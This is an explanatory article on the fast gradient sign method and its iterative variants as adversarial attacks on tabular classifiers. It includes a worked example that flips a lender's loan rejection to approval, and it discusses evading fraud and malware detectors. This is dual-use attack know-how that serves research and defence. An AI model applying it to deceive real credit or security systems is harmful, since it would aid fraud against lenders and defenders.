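# The fast gradient sign method against tabular classifiers

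## Classifiers, gradients and the contents of a table row

A tabular classifier assigns a class to a row of a table. The row may describe a loan application, a hospital patient, a network connection or a computer program, and the class may be a decision to grant or refuse, or a label such as harmless or malicious. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a model go wrong by changing every number in its input once, by the same small amount, each in the direction that raises the model's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for images, where the numbers are the brightness values of pixels. A table holds ages, incomes, yes-or-no answers and job categories, and a step that suits pixels may not suit those.

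Many people would like a tabular classifier to misclassify them. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) assembles five public datasets for comparing how well models withstand attack, and lists the output that the attack tries to flip in each.

| What a row describes | Output to flip | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit request | Rejected request | 1,220,092 | 28 |
| A network connection | Malicious connection | 198,128 | 756 |
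| A web address | Malicious address | 11,430 | 63 |
| A computer program | Malicious software | 17,584 | 24,222 |
| An intensive-care patient | Expected survival | 91,713 | 186 |

A feature is one input to the model, so a credit request here has 28 columns and a program has more than 24,000. The motives in the first four cases are clear. For example, a refused applicant wants the loan, and someone who runs a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) wants its traffic to look ordinary. It is harder to say who would gain from changing an intensive-care record, and that test mostly measures how easily the prediction changes. Fraud is another case with a clear motive. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical detector that lets a fraudulent payment through once its amount goes from 100 to 101 euros.

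### The loan row

An invented loan application, called the loan row below, describes a 40-year-old applicant with an income of 50,000, one past default, a mortgage and salaried employment. Its five columns are of four kinds. Income is continuous, so any amount within its range makes sense. Age and the number of past defaults are integers. The mortgage column is binary, yes or no. Employment is categorical, meaning its value comes from a fixed set of names, here "salaried", "self-employed" and "unemployed".

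A model that does arithmetic on its inputs needs all of this as numbers, preferably of similar size, since otherwise an income in the tens of thousands would swamp a default count that never exceeds 4. Min–max scaling takes care of the size. For each numerical column it subtracts the smallest possible value and divides by the width of the range:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

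Min-max scaling maps the smallest value in a column to 0 and the largest to 1. Ages in the invented table run from 18 to 90, so an age of 40 becomes (40 − 18) / (90 − 18) = 22/72, or about 0.306. Multiplying by 72 and adding 18 converts the scaled value back to years.

Categories need different treatment. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would place "self-employed" halfway between the other two, which is meaningless. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest.

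| Column | Kind | Value | Possible values | Input to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Integer | 40 | 18 to 90 | 0.306 |
| Income | Continuous | 50,000 | 0 to 500,000 | 0.1 |
| Past defaults | Integer | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.25 |
| Mortgage | Binary | Yes | No or yes | 1 |
| Employment | Categorical | Salaried | Salaried, self-employed, unemployed | 1, 0, 0 |

Five columns have become seven numbers: 0.306, 0.1, 0.25, 1, 1, 0, 0. The last three encode a single column, and most combinations of three numbers would be meaningless in their place. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), whose software tests tabular classifiers under attack, counts a one-hot group like this as valid only if one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Integer columns are restricted too, although scaling hides it. The number of defaults can only scale to 0, 0.25,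 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a scaled value of 0.3 would mean 1.2 defaults. A valid row obeys all the table's rules of this sort, including any that link one column to another.

### Score, loss and gradient

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier in common use, and the one on which the whole mechanism is easiest to see. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

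z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs (n is 7 for the loan row), and training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. The score z can be any number, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability for one of the two classes. A score of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. The model normally picks the class with the larger probability.

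The loss measures how wrong the model is on a row whose true class is known. Goodfellow and colleagues label the two classes y = 1 and y = −1 and use the loss

J = log(1 + e^(−yz))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. With a score of 2, the loss is about 0.13 if the true class is 1, and about 2.13 if the true class is −1. So a confident mistake costs far more than a confident right answer, and the loss keeps growing as the mistake gets more confident.

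The gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one number grows and the others stay fixed. Training keeps the row fixed, computes the slopes with respect to the weights, and adjusts each weight to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the inputs to change the row so that the loss increases. For the loan row, this loss gradient has seven entries, one each for age, income, past defaults, the mortgage and the three employment columns. Inkawhich (2018) compares the two uses in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, and notes that both rely on the same backward pass through the model.

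For logistic regression the slopes have a short formula. The entry for feature i is

∂J/∂xᵢ = −y · p · wᵢ

where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. Suppose the true class is −1, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.2, and some feature has a weight of 3. The slope is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and adding 0.01 to that feature raises the loss by about 0.006. This is only a local figure. The slope changes as the row moves, so the estimate gets worse for bigger changes.

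### The models that people use on tables

A neural network stacks layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function between layers. Its loss gradient has no one-line formula, but backpropagation computes it exactly and with little computation by working backwards from the loss, one layer at a time.

Tree ensembles combine many decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, and ends at a leaf that holds a score or a class. A random forest grows many trees separately and combines their outputs. Gradient boosting, for which XGBoost is a widely used program, adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the sum so far. Gradients help to build the trees in boosting, but a finished ensemble of either kind has no useful gradient with respect to the input, because its output jumps at thresholds and is flat between them.

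This matters because tree models are widely used on tabular data. *The Forgotten Domain*, a summary of the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, lists decision trees and gradient-boosted models alongside tabular neural networks as the models that industry most often deploys. Simonetto and colleagues write that random forests and XGBoost often outperform deep neural networks on tables, although the five neural architectures in their benchmark performed on par with XGBoost.

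The newest family is the pretrained tabular model. TabPFN, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind large language models), was the first of these for small tables, according to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). Its developers train it once on a huge number of artificial tables. A user then gives it labelled rows and the row to classify, and it returns a prediction without further training. TabICL, a later model of the same type, handles up to 500,000 rows and 500 features. These models are now competitive with older favourites such as XGBoost. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's average score over 49 classification datasets was 0.854, against 0.828 for XGBoost (higher is better).

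### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the usual formal version, which comes from work on images. Take a row x with true class y, and a classifier f. The altered row x′ is adversarial if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε, the budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. Size can be measured in several ways, and FGSM uses the max norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. For example, if a row's scaled age changes by 0.01 and its scaled income by 0.03, the size of the change is 0.03.

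The definition relies on y still being the right answer after the change. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when its pixels are slightly brighter, but it is much less clear that an applicant's credit risk stays the same when their income changes.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates attacks at the training stage, where the attacker tampers with the data or the model during training, from attacks at the deployment stage, where the attacker can only change the inputs to a finished model. Attacks that use adversarial examples happen at the deployment stage and are usually called evasion.

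How an attacker obtains a gradient depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute the loss gradient directly. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a worst-case test. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the architecture or of how the system turns raw records into features. Knowing how the features are built matters a lot in finance, healthcare and security. A lender may add columns computed from its own records before the model runs, and Simonetto and colleagues point out that a loan applicant has no access to those.

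In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the real system trains a substitute model on similar data, computes adversarial examples using the substitute's gradients, and submits them to the real system. The same approach offers a way to attack a tree ensemble with a method that needs gradients. It can work because models with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. There is less evidence for tabular data, where only 15 of the 53 papers reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues test whether their examples transfer from one model to another.

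### A small field

Those 53 papers are the best available measure of the research on tables. The reviewers searched four academic databases in February and March 2025, followed citations forwards and backwards, and kept the papers that propose a new attack on tabular models, which yielded 61 attacks. Of the papers, 24 deal with tables in general, 19 with cybersecurity, 5 with finance and 5 with other areas. They appeared in 46 different venues. The number of papers grew from 2018 to a peak in 2021 and then levelled off, which the reviewers tentatively attribute to rising interest in foundation models and generative AI.

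Nobody seems to have made a matching count for images, so any comparison is rough. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples for all types of data, which had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's continuation of the list had added another 2,806 by 1 September 2026. Both lists include defences, attacks on language models and much else, and an automatic classifier picks the newer entries, so comparing 53 with 13,697 exaggerates the gap. Even so, most robustness methods and benchmarks still concentrate on images, according to *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), and Silva and colleagues were still writing in November 2026 that tables had received much less work than computer vision.

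Research on tabular attacks also borrows heavily from image research for its methods. Of the 19 attacks in the review that work purely from gradients, 13 adapt an attack first built for images, usually by adding a step that pushes the altered row back towards validity. Plain FGSM is missing from that tally because the reviewers left out papers that only run established attacks. The 53 therefore exclude studies that apply the 2014 method unchanged to loan or network data, and the review contains little information about how common such studies are.

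## How one signed step is computed

FGSM approximates the change to an input that raises the loss most while moving no feature by more than the budget ε. The exact change is generally too hard to compute when the model is a neural network, so FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, under which the best change has a one-line formula.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the loss gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y), with entries g₁ to gₙ, and δ for the change that the attacker adds to the row x. Close to x, the loss is roughly

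J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each product is a slope multiplied by a distance. J(x, y) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximize the sum of the products while keeping the max norm of δ at or below ε.

The max norm makes this easy, because capping the largest single change at ε means capping every feature separately: each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. Using the full ε on income leaves the full ε available for age, and the attacker can maximise each product alone. If gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. Either way the product equals ε|gᵢ|. The sign function, which returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zero, covers all the cases at once, and for the whole row this gives

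x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) show in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* that the error in this estimate is of order ε², so halving a small ε cuts the error to about a quarter.

The sum has one term per feature, so the number of features matters. Goodfellow and colleagues note that for a linear score whose n weights have average magnitude m, the step moves the score by εmn, although the max norm of the change to the input is only ε. They base their explanation of why adversarial examples exist on the way these many tiny changes add up to a large one.

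### The algorithm

1. Forward pass: run the model on the row and compute the loss for the label y.
2. Backward pass: backpropagate from the loss to the inputs, with the weights fixed, to get one slope per input.
3. Sign: replace each slope with 1, −1 or 0.
4. Add: multiply the signs by ε and add them to the row.
5. Clip: move any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest end of it. For min–max scaled features the range is 0 to 1.

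Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that the whole attack needs only one backpropagation, which is why the method is called "fast". In exchange, it does not try to find the smallest change that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method's designers aimed for speed rather than the best possible example.

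The original formula does not include clipping. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a step used in practice to keep an image within its valid range. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, lets the user switch it on, according to *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018). Two programs running "FGSM with ε = 0.1" on the same row can therefore return different results.

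The label y is usually the true class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, recommend using the class that the model predicts instead, because a model trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the true class from the pattern of changes. The choice makes no difference on rows that the model gets right. On a row that it gets wrong, using the true label pushes the row further into the wrong class, while using the predicted label pushes it away from that class and may correct the mistake.

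### One step on the loan row

Suppose a lender uses logistic regression to decide on loans, with class 1 meaning "approve" and class −1 meaning "reject". The weights are 0.5 for age, 4 for income, −3 for past defaults, 0.3 for a mortgage, 0.6 for salaried, 0.1 for self-employed and −0.9 for unemployed, and the constant is −1.05. The score of the loan row is

z = 0.5 × 0.306 + 4 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 − 1.05 = −0.347

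which gives an approval probability of 0.414. The model rejects the application, and "reject" is the correct label. The applicant wants an approval.

Since y is −1 and the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.414, the slope −y·p·wᵢ is 0.414 times each weight. The table shows the step with ε = 0.1, before clipping.

| Input | Value | Weight | Slope of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
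| Age | 0.306 | 0.5 | 0.207 | +0.1 | 0.406 |
| Income | 0.1 | 4 | 1.656 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Past defaults | 0.25 | −3 | −1.242 | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| Mortgage | 1 | 0.3 | 0.124 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| Salaried | 1 | 0.6 | 0.248 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| Self-employed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.041 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unemployed | 0 | −0.9 | −0.373 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each change raises the score by 0.1 times the absolute value of that feature's weight. These absolute values add up to 9.4, so the score rises by 0.94, from −0.347 to 0.593. The approval probability becomes 0.644, and the model approves the loan.

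Income and past defaults account for 0.7 of the 0.94. The self-employed column accounts for only 0.01, yet it moves as far as income does. The max norm limits each feature's change separately, so the attacker gains nothing by moving a minor feature less.

Clipping to the range 0 to 1 cancels the changes to mortgage, salaried and unemployed, which together would have added 0.18 to the score. The score then rises by 0.76 and the approval probability is 0.602, which is still an approval. The clipped row is not yet valid because its self-employed column contains 0.1.

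The attack's success depends mostly on the direction of the changes. If the attacker chose each of the seven signs at random and skipped clipping, the decision would flip only when income went up and defaults went down, which happens one time in four. With the signs of the gradient, it flips for any budget ε above 0.347 / 9.4, or about 0.037. Below that, FGSM fails; at ε = 0.03, the approval probability reaches only 0.484. Kurakin and colleagues note in "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" that the method is not guaranteed to fool the model.

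### Straight scores and curved ones

For logistic regression, no change within the budget raises the loss more than the signed step does. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so the best change to one feature does not depend on the values of the others. When the correct label is "reject", the loss always rises with the score, so the change that raises the score most also raises the loss most. This holds for any ε, and it holds with clipping too, since each feature still has its own limits.

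The straight-line estimate of the loss is inexact because the logistic loss curves. For the loan row at ε = 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 0.1 × 0.414 × 9.4 = 0.389, and the actual rise is 0.498. At ε = 0.05, it gives 0.195 against an actual 0.222. Halving ε reduces the error from 0.109 to 0.027, about a quarter of its previous size, as expected from the ε² rule. The error affects only the estimated size of the rise, which the attacker doesn't need.

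The attack on a linear model is the same for every row of a class. Because p is always positive, the sign of −y·p·wᵢ depends only on the label and the weight. FGSM therefore adds the same seven changes, before clipping, to every application that the lender should reject.

A neural network is different because its slopes change from place to place. Increasing a feature may raise the loss at first and then lower it, and the best direction for one feature may depend on how far the others have moved. How much this weakens the attack depends on how strongly the loss curves within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it curves only a little, because designers build common networks out of nearly linear pieces to make them easy to train.

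### The experiments of 2014

The original tests of the method used images. In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories, correctly recognised a panda. After one signed step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence. A change of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file after the network converts it to real numbers. This example shows that such a small change can be enough to alter the label, but not how often it is.

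Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on the whole test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The error rate in the table is the share of attacked test images that the model misclassifies, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to its wrong answers.

| Images | Model | ε | Error rate under attack | Confidence when wrong |
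|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | Not reported |
| MNIST | Shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The step is exactly optimal for logistic regression, which had an error rate of 1.6% at telling 3s from 7s before the attack. A softmax classifier extends logistic regression to more than two classes. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. It therefore consists of linear pieces, and the linear attack worked almost as well on it as on the simple models. An RBF (radial basis function) network is confident only near a fixed centre, and under attack it was often wrong but hardly ever confidently wrong.

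Averaging over models did not help much either. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it used the gradient of a single member. The researchers also traced the maxout network's outputs for one digit as they varied ε, and found that the scores changed in nearly straight lines over a wide range. This is direct evidence for the straight-line approximation, but only from one example.

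MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.25 moves every pixel by a quarter of the range. Inkawhich notes in the PyTorch tutorial that changes to MNIST digits start to show at 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, although people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 figure is on a different scale, because preprocessing had given those pixels a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Later tests on ImageNet showed the limits of the linear approximation. Kurakin and colleagues report in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that the error rate under FGSM stayed between 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32, with pixels on a scale of 0 to 255. If the loss were linear, a larger step would always do more damage. Accuracy did approach zero at ε = 128, but by then people could not recognise the images.

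### Other limits on the size of the change

The max norm is one choice among several, and the same derivation works for the others. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used three versions of the step against networks that play Atari games. The ℓ2 version limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The best move is then along the gradient itself, scaled to the allowed length:

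δ = ε√n · g / ‖g‖₂

The ℓ2 version limits the Euclidean length of the change to ε√n, which is the length of a change that moves all n features by ε. The ℓ1 version limits the sum of the absolute changes to εn. The best step under the ℓ1 limit changes the feature with the steepest slope first, and moves on to the next steepest only if that feature reaches the end of its range.

On the loan row with ε = 0.1 the three versions do the following.

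| Limit | Budget | Income | Past defaults | Other five inputs | Rise in score | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 0.1 per feature | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 each | 0.94 | 0.644 |
| ℓ2 | Length 0.265 | +0.206 | −0.154 | At most 0.046 each | 1.36 | 0.734 |
| ℓ1 | Total 0.7 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.921 |

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps do more damage partly because their limits allow a wider range of changes. Every change that fits the max-norm limit also fits the ℓ2 limit, and every change that fits the ℓ2 limit fits the ℓ1 limit. So when Huang and colleagues found that ℓ1 attacks lowered game scores the most for a given ε, the way the budgets were matched was at least part of the reason. For tables, the difference in shape is perhaps more interesting, because the ℓ1 step changes one column a lot while the max-norm step changes every column a little.

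The fast gradient value method is a variant that adds ε times the raw gradient instead of ε times its sign. Its steps shrink when the model is confidently right, because all the slopes shrink together. The CleverHans report omits the sign from its FGSM formula, so code written from that formula will implement the fast gradient value method instead.

### Choosing the wrong answer

FGSM as derived so far pushes a row away from its correct class and leaves open where it ends up. The targeted version picks a wrong class t and lowers the loss for that class:

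x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants the model to fit the label t better. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical for logistic regression. For the loan row, the slopes of the loss for "approve" are −0.586 times the weights, and subtracting their signs gives exactly the changes in the table above. With many classes, the two steps can differ. ImageNet contains several breeds of sled dog, and an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, which tends to be something completely different, such as an aeroplane.

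### Repeating the step

If the gradient is only reliable near the row, an obvious remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient and step again. The basic iterative method (BIM), from the same physical-world paper, does this. It starts at the original input x and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

where α is a step size smaller than ε. Clip here enforces two limits at once: no feature may end up more than ε from its original value, and none may leave its valid range. On images, Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 out of 255 per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, so a budget of 8 meant 10 steps.

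Several small steps can raise the score when one large step does not. Suppose that in a different lender's model, income adds to the score at a rate of 4 until scaled income reaches 0.15, then subtracts at the same rate. Income of 0.1 contributes 0.4. A single step with ε = 0.1 moves income past the peak to 0.2, where it again contributes 0.4, so the attacker gains nothing. Steps of 0.02 move income to 0.12, then 0.14, then 0.16, where the slope is negative and the next step goes back to 0.14. The contribution settles at 0.56, close to the maximum of 0.6. On the original logistic regression, ten steps of 0.01 end at the same point as one step of 0.1 because the signs never change.

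Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start. *Torchattacks* (2020), a collection of attacks for PyTorch, gives the standard version, which adds a random number between −ε and ε to every feature, then repeats signed steps of size α, projecting the result back to within ε of the original after each one. Under the max norm, projecting just means clipping each feature. Chan's lecture slides *Max-loss attack and regularized attack* (2020) also use the name PGD for a version that limits the size of each step and keeps values between 0 and 1 but doesn't cap the total change, so the input can move further from the original with every step.

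Because the start is random, the attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their later tests were consistent with the conjecture but didn't prove it, since a rare point with a much higher loss could still exist.

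PGD is the stronger test on images. A CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, all with ε = 8/255. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Finlay and colleagues compared seven attacks on image classifiers and found iterated FGSM the most effective in the max norm on every model and defence they tried. In their 2018 MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues advise against using FGSM for either attack or defence.

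Mądry and colleagues observe in their 2017 paper that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. Repeating the step also does not always make the attack stronger, as the figures in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* show. The paper reports the accuracy of Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, for budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
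|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps away from the true class (BIM) | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Taking many steps towards a fixed target broke the classifier almost completely, but taking many steps away from the true class did little better than a single step.

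One-step attacks keep one advantage over many-step attacks, in that their examples fooled other models more often. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that one-step methods are the better choice for an attacker who has to work through a substitute model. That may matter for tabular data, where a transfer attack is one way to attack a tree ensemble, but the finding comes from ImageNet networks that were fairly similar to one another.

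### When the gradient is zero

FGSM does not change a feature whose slope is exactly zero, and if every slope is zero it returns the row unchanged. Repeating the step then has no effect, because the gradient is still zero. A small nonzero slope still moves the feature by the full step, because the sign discards the slope's size. For example, a model that gives the wrong class a probability of one in a billion still has slopes with the right signs.

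Rounding can spoil this computation. If a program uses 32-bit numbers and computes the probability of the wrong class as 1 minus the probability of the right one, the result rounds to exactly zero once the score for the right class passes about 17. The model then looks immune, although an attacker using more precise arithmetic could fool it. Similar rounding may also be why BIM stalled on Inception v3, since the gradient of the loss for the true class vanishes when the model is completely sure of that class, while the gradient of the loss for an unlikely target class stays large.

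Some models have a zero gradient by construction. One game-playing network that Huang and colleagues attacked always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A tiny change to the screen almost never changes that action, so the gradient of the loss is zero for nearly all inputs. To get a usable gradient, they converted the estimated values into smooth probabilities while computing the attack, but left the network itself unchanged.

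A non-zero gradient can also point the wrong way if the loss has a small dip or bump at the row. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a remedy that needs only one backpropagation. The attacker first moves every feature by a small amount α in a random direction, then computes the gradient at the new point and takes a signed step of ε − α. Against an Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples, this succeeded more often than either plain FGSM or two steps of BIM. A random move should not improve on following the gradient, so the result suggests that the gradient at the original image was pointing the wrong way.

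If no useful gradient exists anywhere, an attacker can estimate one from the model's outputs. CleverHans includes one such method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which nudges the input in random directions and measures how the loss changes. SPSA requires many runs of the model, while FGSM requires one forward and one backward pass.

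## What one step size assumes: pixels and numerical features

FGSM uses the same step size for every input feature. That suits pixels, because they all measure brightness in the same unit and over the same range, and with 256 possible levels they are close to continuous. Someone with the image file can edit any pixel without changing the others, and people usually overlook a small change spread over the whole picture.

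Pixels also offer a reason for choosing a particular ε. A file with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should therefore give two images the same label if every pixel differs by less than this, at least when the classes are well separated. A model that changes its label within an ε this small is making a mistake.

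This reasoning does not cover the budget of 0.25 that they used on MNIST, which is about 64 of the 255 steps. They justify it in a footnote on the grounds that MNIST digits are essentially binary, since each pixel records either ink or no ink. They therefore expect a classifier to cope with changes within a band of width 0.5, and they note that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Even for images, then, a sensible budget depends on what the numbers mean. One budget works for all 784 pixels of a digit because they all mean the same kind of thing.

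Unlike pixels, the columns of a table can measure different things. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, point out that one column may hold a salary, another an age and another a marital status. The columns also differ in precision. If the lender records income to the cent, the smallest change to the loan row's scaled income is 0.01/500,000, or 0.00000002. The smallest change to age is one year, or 0.014, and the smallest change to past defaults is one default, or 0.25. A budget of 0.1 is therefore five million times the smallest change to income but less than half the smallest change to past defaults.

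Tables also have no equivalent of a change too small for the eye to notice. Most people can name what a picture shows and notice when someone has tampered with it, but judging a row takes expertise, as Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) note in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. Kireev and colleagues doubt that imperceptibility even applies to tables. In their example, a fraudster raises a payment from $200 to $201, or sends it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone, and it is unclear which of these changes counts as imperceptible. A fraudster who could get a payment of $2,000 past the detector would have little reason to care whether the change was imperceptible.

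### Does the number of features matter?

FGSM could be weaker on tables than on images because tables usually have fewer inputs. It shifts a linear score by ε × m × n, where m is the average weight and n is the number of features. With ε = 0.25 and m = 0.1, the shift is 19.6 for a digit image with 784 pixels and 0.7 for a credit request with 28 features. If the model starts at a score of −2, it gives the wrong class a probability of 0.12. Adding 0.7 raises this to 0.21, which doesn't change the prediction, while adding 19.6 makes the model almost certain of the wrong class.

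Some tables are wide, though, and the 756 features of a network connection would give a shift of 18.9. The average weight also differs between models. The loan model has only seven inputs, but its weights average 1.34, so a budget of 0.1 can move its score by 0.94.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument from dimension. They agree that the shift grows in proportion to n, but say the score does too if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the ratio between the two stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, giving about 50 times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a change with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small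 images and 31 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples, which shows that linear models are not always easy to fool. It separates images whose right half is black from images whose right half is white, while the left half is random noise. The trained weights are close to zero on the left and uniform on the right. Following the gradient to the boundary turns the right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. They suggest that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes lies close to the data. If the data hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt along it without causing more mistakes on ordinary examples, and a small push in that direction then crosses the boundary. In their experiments, stronger regularisation, which penalises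 large weights, reduced the effect.

Whether the ordinary score grows as fast as the shift depends on the weights. If they are random and of mixed sign, most of the products wᵢxᵢ cancel, and the score grows only in proportion to √n. The terms of the shift don't cancel, because the signed step gives them all the same sign. In an enlarged image, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and if a classifier gives them similar weights, its score grows as fast as the shift.

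Training usually starts with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the signal equally strong from layer to layer. Substituting this for m in ε × m × n gives a shift proportional to ε√n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same growth holds for most standard feedforward networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. By this rule, going from 28 features to 756 would make the shift about 5 times larger, compared with 27 times larger in the original argument.

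They then checked whether the growth remains after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. Accuracy did not depend on the size, but vulnerability to attack rose with √n. Training on attacked images reduced this rise and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. An enlarged photograph contains no new information, so a network could in principle be as robust on it as on the original, but ordinary training did not produce such a network.

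Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a related result for one step along the raw gradient. On a random two-layer network with n inputs, a step only about 1/√n as long as the input is enough to change the predicted class. In one experiment in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021), however, the width of the gap that a flat boundary could leave between the classes predicted robustness better than the number of inputs did.

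The other part of the 2014 explanation is that networks behave almost linearly near an input. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between them. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they computed every border on the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. These lines crossed many borders. In one set of tests, they crossed a median of 1.36 times as many as lines of the same length in random directions. On average, the slopes along the way differed from the slopes at the start by more than 250%.

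This is strong evidence against the linear picture of those networks. FGSM had still changed the predicted class of the images in the test, so the step can work even where the linear estimate of the loss is badly wrong. The size of the change to the pixels probably matters too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used changes of 0.5% of the pixel range and found that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability very closely.

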